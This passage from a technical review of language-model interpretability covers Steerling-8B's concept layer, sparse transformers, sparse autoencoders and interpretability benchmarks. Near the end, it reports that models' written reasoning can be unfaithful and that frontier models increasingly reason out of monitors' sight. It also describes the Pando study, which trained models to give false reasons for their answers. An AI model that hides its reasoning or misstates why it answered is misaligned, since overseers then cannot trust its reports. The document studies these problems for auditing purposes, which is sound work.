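They also tested whether people recognised the concepts. Participants saw the words most typical of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. Machine-made names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. The names in the sample therefore fit the labelled text, but the model could still learn to use a concept for something else.

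For each token, the main network produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. An ordinary language model computes its output directly from this list. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

hidden state = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the 33,000 labelled, or known, concepts. The second part, u, is a weighted sum of about 100,000 unknown concepts that the model forms by itself during training, and ε is whatever remains. The score for each possible next token y is then

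score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is a fixed list of weights for that token. The first two terms are themselves sums over concepts, so a reader can see, for example, that a concept for court proceedings added 1.8 points to the score of "plaintiff" (an invented number). In its final form, the model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token. That is still up to 160 terms for one word.

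The sum is exact, as in an additive model, but it covers only the last step. The concept layer holds about 4% of the parameters. The other 96% produce the hidden state and set the concepts' weights, and nobody can follow how. Madsen and colleagues accept this and describe inherent interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries". Steerling resembles the tabular network that computes a new linear formula for every applicant, except that Steerling's terms were given meanings in advance.

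### A trained "absent" state

Steerling can handle missing words because it is a *diffusion language model*. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order. During training, it learns to fill in random tokens that have been replaced with a mask symbol. Masking a word thus gives the model a familiar input that marks the word as unknown, unlike the damaged inputs in many removal tests.

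The tool for explaining which input words mattered uses integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline, rather than simply masking each word. Madsen and colleagues describe the route from mask to word as "a path of states the model was trained on", but the model was trained only on the two ends of that path, whole masks and whole words, and not on the mixtures between them.

### Five conditions

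Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a particular kind of explanation, if its training procedure meets five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | What Steerling does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the calculation | Places the concept layer before the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes a variable | Makes the output a sum of contributions |
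| Validity | The change is of a kind the model met in training | Trains on masked text and, later, on altered concepts |
| Interpretation | Each variable's description matches what it encodes | Trains on concept labels |
| Coverage | The variables account for a stated share of the output, and the rest is reported | Discourages reliance on the remainder ε |

The first three conditions concern faithfulness to the model, while the fourth concerns what the concept names mean. Concept leakage breaks the fourth even when the others hold, for example if a concept called "sports" also encodes a person's gender. To discourage this, the developers often replaced the model's concept estimates with the true labels during training. They phased this out in a later stage because the model has to work without labels when people use it.

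Validity also depended on training as well as architecture. After the main training run, the developers tried to steer the model's writing towards 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's direction to the hidden states. About a third of the concepts never became active, however large the addition. The main training run had not included such changes, so the developers added four short training phases to make the model respond to them. A combined score for the concept's presence and the quality of the text, with a maximum of 2, then rose from 1.02 to 1.15. Asking for the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 with the earlier version of the model.

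### What the concept layer costs

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Some wrote from left to right and others used diffusion, and they trained both types with and without the concept layer. They compared the models' *loss*, which is lower when a model gives the correct token a higher probability. Their fitted curves imply these reductions in loss for every tenfold increase in computing power:

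| Type of model | Without concept layer | With concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

The models with the layer improved faster with scale, so there is no sign here that interpretability reduces performance more in larger models. But their advantage in the table is probably misleading, because every model had the same concept library, which took up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million. The smallest models therefore started with a severe disadvantage that disappeared in larger ones.

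Extending the curves to Steerling's size predicts a loss of about 2.25, but its actual loss was 2.72, which confirms that the curves are too steep. A more flexible formula came much closer, predicting 2.61, but Steerling still gave correct tokens about 10% less probability than that formula forecast.

Benchmarks show a larger shortfall. These are average scores on seven tests for the base models, and on a different set of six tests after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to answer requests:

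| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other base models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% below them, which the paper rounds to 10%. Their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling's. After instruction tuning, Steerling is 26% below its peers' average of 45.4. All of these peers date from 2023 to early 2025, so even matching them would leave Steerling far behind the best models of December 2026.

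Neither percentage measures how much the concept layer alone lowers performance. Steerling had less computing power, and Madsen and colleagues also blame their own decisions to mask too much text late in training and to include too little mathematics and code. Both decisions would also have hurt an identical model without the layer. Training such a model at full size would be the clearest test, but the benchmark comparison uses other organisations' models.

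### How much of a prediction has no name

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the score for a token comes from concepts:

concept share = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The share averaged 89% after instruction tuning, which leaves 11% for the unexplained remainder ε. But the 89% includes the unknown concepts, and the developers trained those to reproduce whatever the known concepts leave out. If the known concepts contributed 2 points, the unknown ones 7 and the remainder 1, the concept share would be 90%, although only 20% came from concepts with names before training. (These numbers are invented, because the published measure doesn't separate the two kinds of concept.)

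People can name the unknown concepts afterwards by looking at which tokens each one promotes. These names are post-hoc explanations of part of an interpretable model. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes an unknown concept for British spelling and another for broken characters. On the company's own measure of coherence, the unknown concepts mostly score between 0.20 and 0.30, and the known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. The two kinds of concept also overlap, and the penalty for shared information between them rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning.

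The remainder may matter less than one would expect from its 11% share. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. However, when the developers trained a model without it, performance fell enough that they kept it. One possible explanation is that the model needs the remainder mainly while it is learning.

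### Other ways to build in an explanation

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey designs in which changing a readable part directly changes the output. Most of them combine a readable part with one that isn't:

| Design | What people can read | What they can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack model | Each word has several fixed meanings, and the output is a weighted sum of them | How the network chooses the weights |
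| CB-LLM | Named concepts that contribute to the output | A second channel without names |
| Codebook features | Which entries from a learned list replace each hidden state | What an entry means, until someone investigates it |
| Mixture of experts | Which of several subnetworks process a token | What happens inside each subnetwork |

A mixture of experts is a weak explanation by this standard. A reader learns very little from knowing that subnetwork 14 processed the word "bank" unless someone has found out what that subnetwork does.

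The survey also covers the additive models used for tables and B-cos language models, which adapt the networks whose heatmaps researchers tested on FunnyBirds. It describes a move from structures that people define in advance to sparse structures that emerge during training. The emergent structures scale more easily, but somebody has to work out what they mean.

### Transformers with few connections

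Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the inside of the network readable as well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers, the usual networks behind language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit was connected to only a few others.

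The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of connected units that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer with the same overall loss. Disabling only the units in the circuit severely damaged performance, which is further evidence that the model relies on them.

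One circuit uses only nine connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that record to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.20, so the model correctly closes both. With 2 among 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05, and the model closes one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, and long lists did cause it, even in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

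The evidence for this explanation is unusually good because the explanation correctly predicted mistakes on new kinds of input. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also needed a post-hoc search to find the circuits. The units of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think they would have struggled to trace the circuit without a particular task in mind.

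A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the surviving weights, far more than in ordinary models.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. At a fixed size, removing more weights also made the models less capable, although larger models were both more capable and easier to read.

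They suggest using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its hidden states into those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The sparse model then serves as a surrogate that imitates the ordinary model's internal steps as well as its output.

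### Probes, autoencoders and circuits in ordinary models

Researchers who study an ordinary language model often start with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states. If a probe can tell whether a sentence is negative, the hidden states contain that information. The model may not use it, however, just as a bank's records can contain a postcode that the scoring model ignores. Madsen and colleagues also cite studies in which probes recovered information from randomised networks.

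A *sparse autoencoder* looks for concepts without labels. It approximates a hidden state x as a sum of learned directions d_j, each with a strength z_j, and most strengths are zero. A common version minimises

‖x − Σ z_j d_j‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term measures how much of the hidden state is lost, and the second keeps the number of active directions small. The formula resembles Steerling's concept sum, but an ordinary model doesn't compute its output from these directions.

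In the best results, researchers have found directions that correspond to legal terminology and DNA sequences in small models, and to the Golden Gate Bridge and emotional states in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening or weakening such a direction can change what a model writes, and this causal effect is much better evidence than a probe provides.

Finding some meaningful directions doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover known directions from artificial hidden states. They generated 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions and made each hidden state by adding up about 20 of them.

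When every direction was equally common, the TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK found 3, although it still explained about 67% of the variation in the data. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other three types found between 7% and 9%, but all four explained about 71% of the variation. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct hidden states fairly well from mostly wrong directions.

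Nobody knows the correct directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed random. Some had random directions, and others had random rules for when a direction becomes active. These are the paper's headline results:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing hidden states | 0.79 | 0.85 |
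| Automatic score for interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random versions are stronger than their name suggests because their other components still learned from the data, and one version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. The comparison shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that trained autoencoders have learned the right thing, but it doesn't prove that they learn nothing. Similarly, an edge filter's good scores on the tetromino images made high scores there less impressive.

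Researchers can also trace how directions influence one another to obtain circuits for an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues say earlier work found such circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models. They add that the method doesn't fully explain how a model decides which earlier tokens to use, and that it gives clean results only when each prompt is analysed separately. Another method produced circuits with thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections, too many for anyone to read in the way they can read the nine connections for quotation marks.

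### Reasoning that people can see

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Madsen and colleagues treat this reasoning as a post-hoc explanation that may have nothing to do with the real calculation. This is only partly fair, because the model uses its earlier text as input for the next token, so the written reasoning can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the model may also reach the answer without needing the text, or the text may leave out what decided the answer.

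The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It added that other oversight methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

To find out whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, researchers need models for which they already know the reason for an answer.

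### Planting a rule in a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to follow hidden decision trees. Each model receives ten labelled features, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answers yes or no. Its tree uses one to four of these features. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree in more than 95% of validation cases, so they knew the correct explanation of nearly every answer.

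*Pando* also controlled how the models explained themselves. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after the answer, a third learned to give a false reason based on other features, and a third received no training in explanation. The reason comes after the answer and can't have influenced it, so *Pando* tests post-hoc explanations, not the reasoning a model uses to reach its answer.

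Another language model then saw ten examples of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information from one tool. It had to guess the rule, and a second language model applied the guess to 90 new cases. These are the percentages of decisions predicted correctly:

| Extra information | No training in explanation | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
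| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The model's own explanation was the most useful when it was true, but worse than having no explanation when it was false. An auditor usually can't tell whether it is true. Relevance patching, which is related to layer-wise relevance propagation, helped in all three groups, but sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing didn't reliably help in any.

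Even the best tool added only about 4 to 6 percentage points, and each score is uncertain by about 2 points either way. A simple program that used only the ten examples, but assumed that the rule was a decision tree, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped nearly as much as the best access to the model's internals, but an auditor of a real model wouldn't know that form.

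Prediction accuracy understates how much relevance patching revealed. For models with no training in explanation, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the right features from 61.6% to 78.4%. To predict the decisions, though, the guesser also needs the exact thresholds and the order of the questions. When the tree used four features, prediction accuracy was between 57% and 61% with every tool.

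Zhong and colleagues also found that relevance patching gave high scores to features that affected the decision, while the scores from several other tools depended mostly on which feature was being scored, regardless of the rule. Those tools may fail only on this kind of task. The language models were small, with about 2 billion parameters, and the rules concerned labelled features instead of free text.

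### Known circuits

*Pando* plants a rule in a network but doesn't fix how the network carries it out. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) also fixes where each step happens. Gupta and colleagues start with a known algorithm and assign its steps to particular parts of a transformer. They swap internal values between two inputs and train the network to respond as the algorithm would. They also train the parts outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. Researchers can then count how many of the correct connections a circuit-finding method recovers. This training makes the correct answer clear, but it also gives the networks a tidy structure that ordinary ones probably lack.

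The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses ordinary language models. It covers four tasks and five models and has two parts. The first tests how well methods find the circuit for a task, and the second tests how well they find where a model stores an intermediate value, such as a digit carried over in a sum. Ordinary models have no list of correct connections, so the benchmark checks whether the proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

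Methods that estimate the importance of each connection, or learn which ones to keep, did best in the first part. The best method in the second part learns from examples of the value researchers are looking for. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw units, which matches *Pando*'s results even though the tasks are very different.

The three benchmarks test post-hoc methods, and *Pando* adds the models' own statements, but none includes a model with built-in explanations, such as Steerling-8B. Researchers could extend *Pando* by training Steerling on the same decision trees and giving its concept scores to the language model that guesses the rule. The labelled concepts might do badly, because a library of topics and tones may have no concept for "horsepower above 200". Steerling would then have to use its unknown concepts or the remainder, and people would need a post-hoc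 method to find out what those represent.
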